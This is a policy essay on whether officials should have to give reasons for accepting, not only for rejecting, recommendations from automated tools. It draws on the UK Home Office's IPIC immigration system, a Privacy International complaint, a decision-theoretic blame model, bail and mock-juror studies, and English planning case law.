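# Giving reasons for following and for overriding AI recommendations in government

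## What is a duty to give reasons for following AI advice?

A duty to give reasons for following AI advice would require a public official who accepts a computer system's recommendation to record why he agreed with it. Many public bodies require an explanation only when the official rejects the recommendation, and let him accept it with a click. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, built that arrangement into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that picks out people whom immigration officers might act against and suggests the next step. The questions here are whether officials should also have to explain why they accept such recommendations, and whether this would improve their decisions or only make them take longer to write up.

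The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016 with three sets of rules and has added more since 2019. In April 2023 PublicTechnology's *Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (2023) reported a contract to extend it. Nearly everything public about how it works comes from redacted training manuals and impact assessments that campaigners and lawyers obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The fullest account is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a London campaign group's complaint to the UK's data-protection regulator, which argues one side of a dispute. It cites the manuals closely when describing screens and menus, but its conclusions about the redacted parts are the group's own inferences.

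### The caseworker's steps

A manager sets up a working group for one kind of enforcement action and assigns caseworkers to it. IPIC then gives the group recommendations. In the version used to prepare people for removal from the country, a "get next" function sets the order of cases, and staff can apply filters, such as age and nationality, that move some people to the front.

Each case has tabs for personal details, documentation, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. Under the manual, the caseworker should also check the department's main case databases before judging whether IPIC's recommendation is appropriate. He can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

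If the official accepts a recommendation, he gives no explanation, and the record shows only a status and a date. If he rejects it, he must answer the question "why do you want to reject this case" by choosing from a drop-down menu. The Home Office has redacted every option on that menu except the catch-all, "reason not listed". He can type an explanation in a further box but may leave it empty, so the only reason he must give is the menu choice. He must also update other Home Office systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. To put a case on hold, he must also choose a reason from a menu, for instance that he is escalating it to a manager.

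The deadlines also differ. In the removal version, and in several others, the caseworker has five days to change an acceptance and twenty to change a rejection. (The version for people whom the Home Office refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, the post-Brexit residence scheme for Europeans, has no such periods, and cases move on when the next weekly batch arrives.) Privacy International considers the longer period for rejections a nudge towards acceptance, because the caseworker has four times as long to reconsider them. The reason may instead be that only accepted cases go on to a further step. Either way, the effect on the person concerned is the same, because the caseworker can no longer undo an acceptance in the tool after five days.

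According to the manuals, the rejection reasons help staff find faults in the rules and the data. That is a sensible purpose, and it suggests that the Home Office designed the menu for reporting faults and gave little thought to accountability. But the menu doesn't capture the errors that matter most, the bad recommendations that caseworkers miss, because the people who maintain the rules receive a reason only when a caseworker rejects a recommendation. The Home Office says that it also checks a random sample of data every year, which could pick up some of these errors.

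There is a little evidence on how staff behave. The Home Office's own evaluation of the pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, and proposed revising the list of rejection reasons because users chose "not listed" disproportionately often. Privacy International presents both findings as signs that the department knew of the risk of rubber-stamping. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because better recommendations would also raise it and nobody outside the department knows how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The overuse of "not listed" is stronger evidence, but of a different problem. Staff who had to give a reason often gave a boilerplate one that would fit any case and so explained nothing about the case in question.

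### What the tool is for

IPIC applies "business rules" written by Home Office staff, each of which includes or excludes records on set conditions and returns the matches in order of priority. It is not a machine learning model trained on past cases, so calling it "AI" stretches the word. But the caseworker is in the same position whatever produced the recommendation. He sees a name and a proposed action, and he has to decide whether to go along with it.

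*Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, records the Home Office's account of IPIC. The department said that it uses IPIC only to make recommendations, encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The department also said that it does not use IPIC for applications to enter or remain in the UK, or for decisions to impose removal directions, grant immigration bail or set bail conditions. On this account, the tool only suggests which case staff should pick up next.

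Privacy International concedes that the denial may be strictly true, since IPIC does not seem to refuse anyone leave to remain. But it objects that the manuals and other Home Office documents show recommendations closely tied to serious decisions. The Home Office told the borders inspectorate in 2019 that the version for reporting centres covered "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they attend a required appointment. Another version recommends who should report digitally, which the department can describe as a way of applying a bail condition rather than a condition itself. In a version for sanctions, accepting a recommendation makes a case suitable for sharing with other government agencies, which Privacy International links to loss of benefits and charges for health care.

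If accepting a recommendation only moves a file up the queue, a missing reason at that point matters little, provided that the official who later orders detention weighs the case afresh and justifies the order. If that official treats the accepted recommendation as settled, there is no record of the reasoning behind the only human judgement in the case. The Commissioner sided with the Home Office's description and did not agree that the training guide indicated a wider use. But he was ruling on whether the department could keep its redactions, which he upheld, and was not examining how caseworkers actually use the tool. He also accepted that IPIC involves no profiling, although Privacy International reads the Home Office's own data-protection assessment as acknowledging profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects.

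### The complaint of August 2025

Privacy International lodged its complaint on 18 August 2025. It covers IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. The group's summary page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists the legal claims that the Home Office did not tell people about the processing, had no clear legal basis for it, collected and kept too much data, and failed to assess the risks properly. The group also argues that review by caseworkers may be so thin that the decisions are in effect fully automated for the purposes of data-protection law. Its main evidence is that caseworkers have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, which it says is true throughout the business rules,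 and that the time limits are unequal.

The group asked the Commissioner to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools or, failing that, to make them comply with the law, above all by telling people how the tools work. It complained that caseworkers did not have to explain why they accepted a recommendation, but it did not ask the Commissioner to require such explanations.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims and that the magazine had approached the Home Office for comment. No public reply from the department to the complaint itself has come to light. The closest is a general statement about AI from the autumn of 2026, made after the campaign organisation Open Rights Group published Chiusi (2026), *Automated Discrimination*, a report that described IPIC as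 opaque. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarised Guardian coverage, the department responded that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims. This response does not address the question of one-sided reasons.

No outcome of the complaint is known either, and Privacy International's page on it listed none as of May 2026. The ICO did reprimand the Home Office in November 2026, but its *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* concerns Helios, a border watchlist system. The reprimand is still somewhat relevant to IPIC because it gives an idea of how far caseworkers can safely rely on the information on their screens. By March 2026 border staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents of inaccurate information through a temporary channel, and the department had removed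 around 5,000 incorrect records.

The government also has a register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. In October 2024 Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* identified it as an existing place where the Home Office could explain IPIC. The department does not appear to have published an entry for the tool.

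### Three possible rules

A recommendation is an output of an AI or rule-based system that proposes a decision to the human official responsible for making it. Deciding as the system recommended is an adoption, and deciding otherwise is an override. Putting a case on hold is neither, since it only postpones the decision.

Suppose IPIC recommends a woman for removal preparation. Her documents are in order and the record shows no pending claim, but the vulnerability tab has a marker from the Home Office's case database for a threat of self-harm.

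With no duty to give reasons, the caseworker follows or overrides the recommendation with a click, and either choice takes him the same effort. A supervisor, a judge or the woman's lawyer who later wants to know whether he noticed the marker will find only a status and a date.

An override-only duty requires officials to give reasons when they override a recommendation but not when they adopt it. IPIC currently works this way. To stop the case because of the marker, the caseworker has to select a reason, perhaps type a sentence, and update another database. To let it go forward, he does nothing more on that screen, though entering the action in the casework system will make work for somebody later. Every IPIC recommendation proposes doing something to a person, so the duty falls on the caseworker who wants to leave someone alone. In a system that recommended granting benefits, the same duty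 would fall on the official who wanted to refuse them. An override-only duty therefore favours whatever the system tends to propose, whether harsh or lenient.

A symmetric duty requires reasons both for adopting a recommendation and for overriding it. To adopt it, the caseworker would have to write, for example, that he opened the marker, that it dates from some years ago, that a later medical report found no current risk, and that preparation for removal can therefore begin. To override it, he would have to write why the marker was reason enough to stop. If he had never looked at the vulnerability tab, he would have to look at it now, write something vague, or make something up. The duty alone does not determine which he does, and a second drop-down menu with "criteria met" as an option would formally satisfy it.

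The symmetric duty is a proposal found in recent writing, and no general statute appears to impose it.

The unfairness of requiring reasons only for overrides does not by itself justify requiring them for adoptions too. If the only trouble with IPIC were that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one, the Home Office could fix this by deleting the rejection menu. Both choices would then take the caseworker the same effort, though the Home Office would lose the error reports that the menu provides. The argument for extending the duty to adoptions, rather than abolishing it for overrides, therefore has to rest on some good that reasons do: they make the official think, give a reviewer something to check, or give the person affected something to dispute. Each of these is an empirical claim and may be false.

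All three rules also apply only once there is a recommendation, so they do not cover the people whom the tool passes over or the filters that decide whose case comes up first. If staff set the filter to one nationality, the caseworker may write excellent reasons on every file without anybody explaining why those cases came up first.

### Deference and inattention

Officials can adopt a bad recommendation for quite different reasons, and the log will look the same. For example, two caseworkers might both accept the recommendation about the woman with the self-harm marker.

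One of them read the marker and thought that the case should stop. He accepted anyway, because if he rejected it and something went wrong his name would stand next to the decision, whereas if he accepted he could point to the tool. This is defensive deference: following a recommendation because it protects the official from blame, not because he thinks it right. His colleague never opened the vulnerability tab. It was the fortieth case of the day, the previous thirty-nine recommendations had looked fine, and he took the fortieth to be fine too. That is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output too readily, even against contrary evidence. (The numbers are invented; no published figure shows how many cases an IPIC caseworker handles.)

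Defensive deference is a response to incentives, whereas automation bias is a failure of attention, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Training staff not to over-trust computers will not help the first caseworker, who did not trust the computer. He might act differently if he could be blamed as much for wrongly following a recommendation as for wrongly overriding one. The second caseworker is not thinking about blame, and might need fewer cases or a screen that stops him accepting a recommendation until he has opened the vulnerability tab. A symmetric duty to give reasons could in principle help with both, because it records who adopted a recommendation and makes them pause before accepting it. It could also fail with both, if the first caseworker writes a defensible reason he does not believe and the second pastes in yesterday's.

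The IPIC documents are better evidence of a third, more ordinary motive, saving effort. Privacy International asked in 2024 what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations under "punishing targets and casework backlogs", given that accepting is less work. The Home Office told the regulator that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, but this answers only part of the concern, because a caseworker with a backlog has a reason to hurry whether or not anyone counts his rejections. Managers can run reports on up to six months of activity in IPIC, but it is unknown whether any manager has held a rejection against a caseworker. IPIC is therefore a proven case of a design that makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, but not of defensive deference.

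### Reasons and explanations

A reason here is an official's own account of why he decided as he did. He can be wrong or dishonest about it, and may have to answer for it. An explanation comes from the system or its makers and describes how the system produced its output. For a rule-based tool like IPIC, an explanation could in principle be exact, stating that a record met specific conditions and none of the exclusions. For a machine-learning model, it would usually be an approximation.

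People often confuse explaining an AI recommendation with giving a reason for following it. "The record met conditions A, B and C" explains why IPIC recommended the woman for removal preparation, but it is not a reason to accept the recommendation, because the caseworker's job was to ask whether meeting those conditions was enough in her case. He can also give a good reason for accepting it ("I read the medical report and it found no current risk") without knowing how the tool ranks cases. So an agency could require its officials to give reasons even if it refuses to disclose the tool's rules, as the Home Office has done on the ground that migrants would use them to evade enforcement.

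The electronic-monitoring tool named in the same complaint filled in parts of the review form automatically. According to Privacy International, its standard text stated that the tool had already considered proportionality, meaning whether continued tagging was justified given its effect on the person. A caseworker could therefore complete a form that appeared to contain an official's reasoning on the most important question in the case without having thought about that question. If software can fulfil a duty to give reasons on the official's behalf, the duty would add text to the file without changing the decision. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, but Privacy International disputes this, citing a letter of May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in an individual case.

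## Why would an official follow AI advice that seems wrong?

An official who defers to protect himself is comparing how each choice might hurt him. A small model of that comparison shows how doubtful a recommendation must look before he rejects it, and which rule changes would matter.

### A model of the official's choice

Let p be the official's own estimate, after reading the file, of the probability that the recommendation is right. He suffers blame Bf (f for following) if he adopts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and Bo (o for overriding) if he overrides one that turns out to be right. The paperwork burden is cf if he adopts and co if he overrides, whatever happens later. All four quantities must be in the same units, such as hours of trouble.

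Adopting costs him (1 − p) × Bf + cf on average, because he gets the blame only if the recommendation was wrong. Overriding costs him p × Bo + co. He adopts when the first sum is smaller, which works out as:

p > (Bf + cf − co) / (Bf + Bo)

The right-hand side is his threshold. If it is below 0.50, he will sometimes adopt recommendations he thinks are probably wrong. The numbers in this table are invented.

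| | Bf | Bo | cf | co | Adopts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, equal paperwork | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Less blame for following, paperwork only for overrides | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Less blame for following, equal paperwork | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Equal blame, paperwork only for overrides | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

Suppose an official thinks an AI recommendation has a one-in-three chance of being right. He has to give reasons only if he overrides it, and his office blames wrong overrides more than wrong adoptions, so he adopts it. If the agency also made him fill in a form for adoptions, he would fill it in and still adopt the recommendation. If the blame were equal, he would reject it, even if he still had to give reasons only for overrides.

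Once the paperwork is equal, cf and co cancel out and the threshold is Bf / (Bf + Bo), however long the forms are. A symmetric duty therefore moves this official's threshold to 0.50 only if it also raises Bf, so that people can blame him for adopting a wrong recommendation without a proper reason.

Requiring reasons for adoptions might narrow the gap in blame by making wrong adoptions easier to find. Bf and Bo are the expected blame for wrongly following and wrongly overriding the advice, so they include the chance that anybody notices the error. Suppose everyone considers the two errors equally bad, at 10 each. A wrong override always comes to light, because the file contains a reason with the official's name on it, while a wrong adoption comes to light four times in ten. Then Bf = 4 and Bo = 10, even though everyone judges the two errors equally. A duty to give reasons only for overrides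 would then discourage them both by taking time and by giving critics something to quote. Reasons for adoptions would give critics the same material about wrong adoptions, provided that somebody reads them.

It could also go the other way, because a tidy paragraph about having considered the medical report may be an official's best defence when an adoption goes wrong. If good documentation cuts the blame for a wrong adoption from 4 to 2, the threshold with equal paperwork falls to 2/12, or about 0.17, which is lower than under the override-only duty. Much depends on whether the reviewer checks that the reason was good or only that one was given.

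Paperwork matters more when blame is unlikely. If both blame figures are divided by ten, to 0.4 and 1, and only overrides still carry one unit of paperwork, the threshold drops below zero and the official adopts every recommendation, including those he is certain are wrong. This happens whenever the extra paperwork for an override exceeds the blame for a wrong adoption. Equalising the paperwork raises the threshold to 0.29, which is much better but still well below 0.50. A caseworker clearing a backlog in IPIC, where the rejection menu is a nuisance and a scandal is unlikely, may be closer to this case than to the ones in the table.

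A target of 0.50 is right only if wrongly adopting a recommendation does as much harm as wrongly overriding one. If preparing a vulnerable woman for removal by mistake is nine times as bad as leaving her alone by mistake, the official should adopt a recommendation to prepare her removal only when he is at least 90% sure it is right.

### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

The official in this model cares only about blame and effort, which is unfair to most officials. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start instead from an official who wants to get the case right. Their running example is a bail judge who can jail a defendant (the safe choice) or release him (the risky one). The judge can err by jailing a person who would have behaved, or by releasing one who then offends or fails to appear, and he agrees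 with the algorithm's designer about how bad each error is.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge incurs a loss of c1 from jailing a defendant needlessly and c2 from a bad release. Without a recommendation, he releases the defendant if the probability of misconduct is no higher than c1 / (c1 + c2). If he departs from a recommendation and is wrong, he incurs an additional loss, Δ. So when the algorithm recommends jail, he releases the defendant only if the probability is no higher than c1 / (c1 + c2 + Δ).

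Suppose c1 is 1 and c2 is 3, so that the judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 25%. If the algorithm recommends jail and Δ is 4, his limit falls to 12.5%. He therefore jails a defendant whose risk he puts at 20%, although he would have released the same man at the same risk without a recommendation. The 20% already includes whatever he learned from the algorithm, so the recommendation changed his decision only by making him more afraid of releasing someone he should have jailed.

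The larger the extra cost, the more often the judge follows the recommendation, and if it is very large he departs from it only when he is practically certain. His decisions get worse because he stops acting on things only he knows, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The damage tends to be worst in uncertain cases. His decisions can even be worse than if he had received no recommendation. That can't happen to a judge who interprets the recommendation correctly and feels no extra cost, since he could always ignore it.

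McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to think Δ exists. The first is institutional pressure, since a bad outcome after a departure from the recommendation invites audits, lawsuits or public anger. They expect this pressure to be stronger for some errors than for others. A doctor who orders a needless test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued, and nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The second reason comes from prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation is the reference point and losses count double, an error made against the recommendation feels twice as bad as the same error made without one.

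The two causes need different remedies. A rule that spreads blame evenly would address the institutional pressure to follow the advice, but it wouldn't help an official who feels worse about mistakes he made on his own initiative.

In an extension, McLaughlin and Spiess replace the penalty for an error with a fixed penalty for any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong. This penalty corresponds to paperwork, and as in the simpler model above, the official may follow a recommendation he knows is mistaken.

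They propose that the designer issue the distorting recommendation less often, or issue none in borderline cases, so that the official relies on what he knows. This remedy involves no written reasons. They also concede that the pull towards the recommendation may improve an official's decisions if his priorities differ from the designer's, for instance because he jails people too readily. These results are theorems about a model, and they don't establish how strong the pull is for any real judge.

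### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky introduced recommendations without changing the predictions behind them, which makes it possible to measure something like that cost. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 first bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that period, court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist based largely on criminal history, and could tell the judge whether the score counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score of 13 or less). It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

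In Kentucky, the judge heard about the case by telephone and decided within a few minutes. He had to give a reason only if he went against the recommendation, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough, so the duty was very light.

After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Albright also compared people on either side of the cut-off, before and after the law, and found a rise of 6.2 points from a base of 16%. The recommendation therefore seems to have done more than inform judges, because it followed mechanically from a risk level they could already hear.

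Some of this effect may have come from new information. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so a few of them may have been learning it for the first time. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not, and concluded that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other cases leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. She also checked people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

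So the recommendation changed decisions in some way other than by improving prediction. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases a defendant on the state's recommendation can share the blame if the release goes badly. She has less evidence for this explanation than for the effect itself. She tested two theories, one about information and one about the consequences of mistakes, and the data fit the second. The direct evidence of motive is anecdotal, such as New York judges telling their courtrooms that the law forced them to release people. Judges may also have complied because a legislature had told them what it wanted. And the requirement to give a reason for an override, which could be as short as two words, began at the same time as the recommendations, so the study can't separate fear of blame from dislike of explaining a decision.

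Albright's claims have become more modest. In the March 2024 version, she put the effect for marginal cases at 50% and described the mechanism as "reputational cover". In the abstract that her employer, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, now displays, she attributes the 30–40% effect to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would include all the explanations above.

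Kentucky also shows that blame doesn't always push an official towards the recommendation. The recommended choice there was the lenient one, and judges get bad press for leniency. In terms of the model, Bf was high and Bo was close to zero, so a cautious judge could easily protect himself by overriding. If Bf is 10 and Bo is 2 (invented figures), and paperwork is ignored, the judge follows a recommendation to release only if he is more than 83% sure that it is right. If the recommendation gives him some cover and cuts Bf to 6, the threshold falls to 75%, so he releases more people but is still reluctant. This matches what happened, since even after the law fewer than half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail.

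An official who wants to avoid blame follows a recommendation when it points to the choice that is safer for him, such as detention for a judge facing voters. This may help explain why *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports frequent overrides in several studies, and describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail decisions around competitive partisan elections, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. Judges may simply become harsher before an election whatever the algorithm recommends, but either way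 they responded to the blame they expected.

### Who gets the blame

All of this assumes that people blame an official more for wrongly overriding advice than for wrongly following it. In 2021, researchers tested this directly with two representative samples of Americans, about 2,800 people in all. Participants read about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others he has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to send the man to prison.

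Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. On average, readers blamed him 9% more when he had agreed with it than when he had decided alone, and about 6% more when he had rejected its advice. The gap between those two figures was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. The effects were small, and a 2022 repeat of the algorithm conditions with about 1,400 people found effects in the same direction that were no longer significant. The safest reading is that advice made hardly any difference to blame. With equal blame, the model's threshold is 0.50, and paperwork is the only remaining pressure on the official to adopt the advice.

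The 2022 experiment offers a possible explanation. Readers who thought the judge should have relied more on his own judgement blamed him more for agreeing with the algorithm, though the researchers doubted how robust this result was. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, readers who trusted experts most blamed him about a third more than those who trusted experts least.

Medical experiments point to a different reason, legal liability. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Bernstein warned in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology,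 72.9% of the mock jurors found the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed if the AI had flagged it, and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

Treating those percentages as amounts of blame is crude, but it lets us use real data in the model. With equal paperwork, the brain-bleed figures put the threshold at 50.0 / (50.0 + 72.9), or 0.41, and the cancer figures put it at 0.45. These thresholds still imply an incentive to defer, but a much weaker one than the invented 0.29. The incentive also shrinks when jurors know how often the AI is wrong. Among those who learned that half of its alerts were false alarms, 48.8% found the radiologist liable for overruling it on the brain bleed, down from 72.9%.

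The judge and the radiologist can each either share the machine's error or make their own against its advice, so it is odd that the results differ. One possible reason is that the bleed was visible on the scan, whereas the judge could only guess what the driver would do. The self-harm marker was also visible on the caseworker's screen, and it counted against adopting the recommendation. If visibility does explain the difference, people might blame him more for following the tool than for refusing, provided they ever learned of the marker.

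The content of the advice also matters. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) asked potential jurors to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, the 2,000 participants were more lenient towards a doctor who had accepted advice to give standard care, but not towards one who had rejected unusual advice and given standard care instead. An official who adopts an expected recommendation is in a better position than one who adopts a strange one.

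Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) presented 1,098 Chinese citizens with errors in public services. Respondents assigned less blame when an AI had made the error or assisted with the decision. This is the clearest evidence that using AI can protect a public body or its staff, and it contradicts the American study of the judge. The two studies differ in country, setting and wording, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a British caseworker. The finding also concerns decisions made with AI in general, so it does not show how much worse it would be for an official to override the AI.

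Officials have always been able to shift blame onto human advisers, and AI may be slightly less useful for this. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher scores put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to behave generously, human advisers scored 37.5 and AI advisers 35.0, so the decision-maker kept most of the responsibility in both cases. The gap was tiny, and participants punished people no less for following a human than for following an AI.

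These experiments measure what strangers think after reading a short scenario. An official's choice depends on how he expects his manager, an inspector, a court or the press to react, and he may expect far worse treatment for overriding the advice than he would really get. If so, evidence that the public blames officials about equally for wrongly following and wrongly overriding advice would change his behaviour only if he heard of it and believed it.

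A person's conduct before a decision may also affect how much blame he gets. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint that Penn State described in March 2026, reports another mock-juror experiment, with 282 participants. The radiologist's perceived liability depended on how the AI fitted into his workflow. An equivalent experiment for caseworkers would vary whether the caseworker had recorded his own view of the case before accepting the recommendation.

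## What have officials long owed when they follow or reject human advice?

Courts have long dealt with public decision-makers who follow or reject someone else's recommendation. English planning law shows most clearly what each choice requires, because the adviser and the decision-maker are different people and the advice is written. Elected councillors on a planning committee vote on whether a large building project may go ahead, after the council's professional planning officers give them a report that ends with a recommendation.

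### Planning committees and their officers

A committee that follows its officers' advice usually doesn't have to give its own reasons. In *Regina v Mendip District Council ex parte Fabre* (2000), Mr Justice Sullivan said that a court looks for the councillors' reasons, not the officer's. But if the councillors followed the officer's recommendation, the court can reasonably infer that they did so for the reasons he gave, unless something suggests otherwise. Solicitors Journal's *The duty to give reasons in planning decisions*, however, describes another judge who thought that a decision-maker might sometimes have to adopt the officer's report expressly, because a court cannot presume that the decision-maker's reasons came from it.

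In Oakley, a 2017 Court of Appeal case, a council's planning committee had rejected its officers' advice. Cambridge City Football Club wanted to build a 3,000-seat stadium on Green Belt land, where planning policy normally prevents building. South Cambridgeshire District Council's officers recommended refusal, but the committee approved the stadium without giving reasons. The lack of reasons was the only ground of challenge in the High Court case, *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council & Anor*. Oakley lost there but won on appeal, and the judges quashed the permission, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal judges quash football stadium permission over failure to give reasons*.

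Lord Justice Elias thought the committee's disagreement with its officers mattered because, without the officers' report to fall back on, a reader often can't tell why the councillors decided as they did. He also thought that people who reject a careful recommendation from a highly experienced officer, on a matter affecting many others, ought to explain themselves. The first argument applies to anybody who leaves a decision unexplained, including an official who accepts a bare recommendation from software. The second depends on how good the adviser is, so it applies to an AI tool only if somebody has shown that the tool is usually right.

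Lord Justice Sales put more weight on policy, according to *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), an analysis on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone. The committee's approval appeared to contradict both the local development plan and the usual protection of the Green Belt, and he thought either conflict was enough to require the committee to give reasons. But he worried that such duties might deter volunteers from council work and slow the planning system.

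Later that year, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the Oakley decision in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A developer wanted to build 521 homes in the Kent Downs, a protected landscape, and a hotel and conference centre on a second site nearby. The council's officers wrote a report of about 135 pages and recommended approving only 365 homes, on condition that the hotel went ahead. The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still be viable, but the developer's consultants disagreed. The committee approved all 521 homes, and the final agreement did not oblige the developer to build the hotel. The permission listed 183 conditions but gave no reasons.

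The council argued that the minutes of the meeting gave its reasons, since they recorded what three supporters of the scheme had said. Lord Carnwath, with whom the other four justices agreed, replied that nobody could be sure most councillors shared those views. Even if they did, the councillors had not explained why they rejected their own advisers' view on viability, or how planting would hide the houses when the officers had called it largely ineffective. In the three years since the permission, the council had not tried to write down its reasons. The court quashed the permission.

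The case was decided on environmental regulations that required the council to publish its main reasons for approving this kind of project, whatever its officers had advised. Lord Carnwath's remarks on the common law, the law that judges develop themselves, were not necessary to the result. He had in mind approvals that go against the officers' advice, face substantial public opposition and depart in a major way from the development plan or another important policy, which is narrower than a rule that anyone who rejects advice must explain why.

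He asked whether the available material leaves genuine doubt about what a committee decided and why, and he applied this test both to committees that follow advice and to those that reject it. If the councillors accept the officers' recommendation, the officers' report may make this clear, and the councillors may not need to add anything. If they reject it, they may need to explain only the points on which they differ.

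England has tried something close to a symmetric duty for these committees. Councils have long had to give reasons for refusing permission, because the applicant can appeal. From 2003 to 2013 they also had to summarise their reasons for granting it, so every decision needed reasons whether or not the committee had followed its officers. The government abolished the duty for approvals after suggestions that it was burdensome and unnecessary, noting that officers' reports typically gave far more detail than the decision notice, so the summary added little. That is a good reason not to make a committee repeat a report, but it doesn't apply where there is no report, as with an accepted recommendation in IPIC.

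A separate 2014 rule requires council officers who grant permissions or licences themselves to record their reasons and any alternatives they rejected. The rule presumably covers officers who grant a licence because software recommended it, so some British officials may already have to explain why they followed AI advice.

### Advice in other settings

Where a person's liberty is at stake, the courts have required officials to give reasons even when they follow the advice they receive. At the time of Doody, a House of Lords case that the Supreme Court relied on in Dover, the Home Secretary decided how long a murderer must serve before the Parole Board could consider his release, after the trial judge had recommended a period. The House of Lords held that the prisoner was entitled to know both the judge's recommendation and the Home Secretary's reasons, because otherwise he had almost no means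 of finding out whether the decision had gone wrong. Lord Mustill added that if the two periods differed, the reasons were bound to show why.

In the European Union, Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002) is the leading case on rejecting scientific advice. *Precautionary Principle*, a journal article, explains that Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The EU banned this use although its scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to human health. The court, now called the General Court, held that EU institutions may disregard such an opinion only if they give specific reasons at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. The institutions met that standard. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the one about reasons.

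The US Clean Air Act has a similar rule for air-quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency must explain the basis of any standard it proposes, summarise what its independent scientific committee recommended, and give reasons for any important difference between the two.

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act covers both following and rejecting advice. Under article 3:50, an authority that departs from advice it had to obtain by law must state this and give its reasons. Under article 3:49, an authority that follows advice can refer to it instead of writing its own reasons, but only if the advice contains the reasons and the person affected has received it. English judges leave the first condition implicit. Article 3:9 also requires the authority to satisfy itself that an adviser who investigated the facts did so carefully. These rules would not formally apply to a tool like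 IPIC, because the Act defines an adviser as a person or body that does not work under the authority's own responsibility.

Under all of these rules, a decision that follows advice still has some reasons behind it, although most of the rules require more explanation for rejecting advice and so seem to support a duty to explain only overrides. The EPA has to justify its standard even when it agrees with its scientists. An English committee that follows its officers' advice without giving its own reasons is relying on their report, but an accepted IPIC recommendation has no such report behind it.

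### Can an AI recommendation supply the reasons?

An officer's report can stand in for a committee's reasons because officers write it before the vote, it addresses the particular application, and the public can read it. In Dover, the officers also presented the report at the meeting and told the committee how the council's advisers had answered the developer's late objection.

The usual legal test of adequate reasons, which Lord Carnwath took from an earlier planning case, is whether a reader can understand why the decision-maker decided as they did and what they concluded on the main points in dispute. For the woman whom IPIC recommends for removal preparation, the main point is whether the self-harm marker should stop the process. The caseworker can adopt the tool's reasons only if they address that question.

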